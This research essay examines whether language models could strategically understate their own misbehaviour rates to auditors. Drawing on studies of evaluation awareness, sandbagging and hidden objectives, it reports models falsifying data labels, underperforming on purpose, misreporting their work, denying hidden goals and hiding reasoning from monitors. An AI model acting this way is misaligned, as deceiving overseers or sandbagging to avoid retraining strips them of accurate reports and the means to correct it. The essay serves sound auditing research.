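Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the reasoning a model writes before answering mentions that possibility. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports rates that vary widely between tests. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' programming tasks with simulated tools, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra through six of its own scenarios and found a rate of 41.1% at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. The rate for GPT-5.5 at high effort was 27.7%.

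Models' output also sometimes expresses suspicion of a test when none is taking place. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' output expressed this suspicion in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

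A model may recognise a test without writing so, so Anthropic also looks at internal activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activations link awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%. According to cheema, Anthropic says little about how awareness changed those choices, so the figures don't show whether it made the models look better or worse. The true rates could also be higher. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic admits models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers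 believe.

All of these figures come from tests that gave the model a task to perform. A question about the model's own conduct is easier to recognize as an audit, because few ordinary users ask how many times out of 100 a model would insult a landlord. A request for five letters with probabilities looks less like an audit, since people also use such prompts to get varied writing. An auditor who worries that the model will answer strategically therefore has a reason to prefer lists of sample answers to direct questions about rates.

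### What a model has to know in order to lie

A model that can't estimate its own rates accurately would have difficulty understating them by a chosen amount. To report a 3% rate as 1%, low enough to pass and high enough to survive a spot check, it would need to estimate the true rate at about 3%. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, plain self-reports hardly followed the measured rates, so few of those models could have understated their rates this precisely.

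A model does not need such knowledge to deny all misconduct. It can answer 0% to every question about misconduct if it knows which kinds of conduct people disapprove of.

A model with weak self-knowledge is left with a flat denial, though, which is the easiest lie to catch when the behaviour is common. A single insult refutes a report of exactly 0%, and if the true rate is 3%, an auditor who reads 100 letters will very probably find one. Even with 250 letters, she would see enough insults to reject a report of 1% only about three times in four.

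Sampling seldom exposes a denial of very rare behaviour, unless the auditor has the model's weights and can use rare-event estimation.

It can fail altogether if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose the model stops producing insults whenever it suspects one. If the auditor replays real requests and the model suspects 9.6% of them, as Astra did with the programming tasks, the 3% rate falls only to 2.7% in her samples. If it suspects 50.6%, as in Apollo's scenarios, the rate falls to 1.5%. If it recognises every request as a test, she sees no insults at all, and her measurements are consistent with a flat denial. The calculation counts only the suspicion that the model voices, so the real drops could be larger.

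Suspicion improves conduct in some models and tests but not in others. In the replayed programming tasks, Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra had about 57% fewer, so suspicion does not seem to explain its better record on these tasks.

Hsu and Arnesen used a test that measures whether an agent respects warnings and restrictions. All six models did worse on it than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. A model that accurately reported how often it ignores warnings in ordinary use would therefore seem to understate its failures by the same amount when compared with its test results. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, but the direction of the gap matters for an audit. Before calling a report false, an auditor has to specify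 which setting the report describes and sample from that setting.

### Evidence of a reason to hide

According to Kumari, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers why a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. It might do so to improve its chances of deployment, to reduce monitoring, or because a person told it to. The same motives would apply when a model is asked how often it misbehaves. But Anthropic raises these motives only as possibilities, and most observed cases of deception come from artificial scenarios.

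*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites a case from Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional capability test and then denied it. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. In tests with Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a tool that has one model audit another, several of the 14 models deceived users, most often in extreme simulated situations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for deceiving users unprompted.

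Programming tasks with planted opportunities to cheat provide a similar example. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) at first thought some of the grader's accusations against Claude Fable 5.2 were mistaken, because the model's account of its work seemed innocent. A closer look showed that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

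In these cases, the models misreported particular acts that were still recorded in the conversation. Misreporting a distribution would mean lying about a tendency, which a model can't look up in the same way. The cases show that models sometimes give false accounts without being told to, which makes strategic misreporting of a distribution more plausible but doesn't show that it happens.

The most direct evidence of a motive would be written reasoning in which the model plans to report a low figure to avoid retraining, but such evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra puts incriminating information in its reasoning less often than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and that when told to sandbag, Astra could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need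 little reasoning, which include writing "0%".

### Models trained to keep a secret

An auditor who questions an ordinary model usually cannot tell whether it is hiding anything. Researchers therefore train models to conceal information the researchers already know, so they can measure how well auditing methods find it.

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of models to conceal information. The first gives hints about a secret word without ever writing it, the second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third answers questions as if it knew the user's sex. All three deny or withhold the knowledge when asked for it. A smaller language model then acted as the auditor, guessing the secret.

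In the best methods, the auditor wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", or had the model write the user's side of the conversation. With these methods, the auditor answered correctly more than 90% of the time about the encoded instruction and the user's sex, although a random guess about the user's sex would be right half the time. The methods did poorly on the secret word.

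Reading the model's internal activations helped the auditor more on ordinary requests, where the model had to use its secret to answer, than on direct questions about the secret. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret, so the activations often contain nothing about it. The same problem would arise with a model that routinely answers 0%, since it can do so without using any estimate of its own behaviour.

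The auditor in this experiment knew that a secret existed and what kind it was. The success rates therefore don't show how often the methods would indicate a secret in a model that has none. If an auditor begins a model's reply with "I insult the landlord with a probability of", the model will probably supply a number whether or not it has that tendency.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models with nothing to conceal. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three kept their full performance but could have harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives. A second team had to identify the underperformers.

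The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one underperformer and wrongly identified all three normal models as underperformers. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. The practice round and main game included only ten models, too few to estimate a general detection rate, but the false positives suggest caution in treating an odd report as a sign of concealment.

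Training a model on a correct answer to a test question was the most useful method. A single example restored the full performance of every underperforming model, though it also raised the scores of some models that had nothing to conceal. The method does not transfer easily to reported distributions, because the correct answer to "How often do you insult landlords?" is the measured rate, and an auditor who already has that rate can check the report without training the model.

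Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to make a model admit to an objective it was concealing. They gave GPT-4.1 a task, a hidden objective and orders to keep the objective secret. In one case, it was told to book conference travel and secretly choose only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, GPT-4.1 consistently denied it. The F1 score for detecting hidden objectives, which combines the share found with the share of detections that were correct, was 0.

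They then trained the model on 770 short exchanges, none of which involved a hidden objective. In each, the model answered a school-level question, wrongly in half of the cases, and then correctly reported whether its answer was right. After this training, the F1 score rose to 0.98, and the model falsely reported having a hidden objective in at most 1% of cases. Further questioning recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

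The trained model admitted to having a hidden objective whether or not it had achieved it, so its admissions revealed its instructions but not its conduct. The models completed their hidden objectives in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, and an auditor would still have to measure how often a model misbehaved.

Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives. Some of the objectives were not plainly harmful, but Li and colleagues also suspect that RLHF has made models reluctant to call themselves harmful. If so, this reluctance persisted after training that got the models to disclose what they had been directly ordered to conceal.

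The effect of the training also seems to depend on what the model believes. In a variant with very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, the researchers trained it to assess its answers by the facts instead of by its own mistaken beliefs, and most of the improvement in honesty disappeared. This may matter for reported distributions, because a model with no good estimate of its own rates has no accurate belief to admit.

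Some of the gain may come from disobedience. The training made the model less likely to follow its system instructions when a user's request conflicted with them (61% of the time, down from 72%), and the order to keep the secret was a system instruction. A model that had acquired an objective in training and hid it without being told to might respond differently.

In all three experiments, researchers trained or instructed the models to conceal something. The experiments test whether models can keep up a denial and whether auditors can recognize it as false, but they give no evidence that a model would begin to conceal something on its own.

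### Keeping the account consistent

An auditor can ask a model the same question in many new conversations. Unless the model has memory across conversations, it cannot see its earlier answers, so it has to invent each false account afresh. Li and colleagues repeated each interrogation ten times and accepted a detail if it appeared in at least half of them. This rule favours true details when a model improvises, since invented details should vary more than remembered ones.

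Repeated questioning does not expose a false account that the model is given in every conversation. Li and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4 an innocent cover story in its instructions. When they wrote the opening of its reply, the model mentioned the cover story in 97% to 100% of interrogations, so taking the majority answer would have yielded the cover story. GPT-4.1 kept up its denials without any cover story, because a simple "no" has no details that could vary between conversations.

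An auditor can also check whether the probabilities a model reports are consistent with one another, which they seldom will be if the model invents a figure each time. Suppose one letter in five goes to a landlord with a foreign name. In separate conversations, the auditor asks how often the model insults landlords with foreign names, how often it insults other landlords, and how often it insults landlords overall. If the first two answers are 3% and 0.5%, the third should be 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 1%.

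An honest model that knows little about itself may also give a wrong report, so a mismatch shows that a report is unreliable but not why. A model that always answers 0% passes the check perfectly.

### Varying the stakes

Trained-in flattery and strategy can both lead a model to report 0.5% when the true figure is 3%. A strategic report should change with the consequences of the answer, whereas habitual flattery should stay much the same. An auditor can test for this difference by holding the distribution prompt fixed and changing a notice before it about those consequences.

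The figures in the table are invented. The model's true rate of insults is 3% under every notice. The strategic model has accurate information about its rate and answers in the way most likely to avoid retraining. The suggestible model treats the notice as a hint about which answer the auditor would like.

| Notice before the question | Accurate report | Trained-in flattery | Suggestible report | Strategic report |
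|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer will read the answer and retrain models that report many insults | 3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| The developer will read the answer and retrain models that report few insults | 3% | 0.5% | 6% | 6% |
| The developer will retrain models that write many insults, but will count the insults itself and ignore the answer | 3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3% |

Reversing the incentive distinguishes habitual flattery from a report that responds to the notice. Under the notice in the bottom row, insults are still clearly unwelcome, but a false answer no longer benefits the model. A suggestible model should still report a low figure there, while a strategic one has no reason to.

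The auditor should vary the signs of an audit in the same way, by asking the same question in an ordinary user's chat and in a message from a safety team. She also has to measure the model's behaviour in both settings, because signs of an audit may change that too. In one of the tasks with an opportunity to cheat, peralice told the models in the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 had reported those rates, the drop in its report would have been accurate. The auditor should therefore compare the report's error, q − π, between settings. peralice's result is tentative, because it comes from a few days' work and a single change to the prompt.

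If an insult appears in 14% of lists under one notice and 5% under another, a test with about 165 independent lists per notice would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one. The model might not treat the notice as true, or it might respond to the prospect of losing access to users but not to the prospect of retraining. Testing notices that describe several kinds of consequence would make a negative result more convincing.

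Existing experiments cover parts of this design, but they measure actions instead of reports. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their performance, but telling them the right or the wrong objective shifted it substantially, in opposite directions. The agents' own guesses about the objective showed the same pattern. According to Infobae, agents succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. The agents seem to have done what they thought the test called for, which looks more like suggestibility than self-protection. An auditor who varied only the incentive could easily confuse the two.

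In Apollo's label task, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in none of the 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. At the original rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the stated harm fell on others and gave Astra a moral reason to be accurate, so the result does not show what it would do if accuracy were against its own interests.

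None of these experiments varied the stakes of a distribution prompt. Neither they nor the earlier tests of self-report found a model that misreported a distribution for strategic reasons without being trained or instructed to conceal something. This is weak evidence that models don't do it, because a test with fixed stakes cannot separate strategy from habit. For example, Blandfort and Pawar's models answered 0% when asked about forbidden tools, but a strategic model would have given the same answer.
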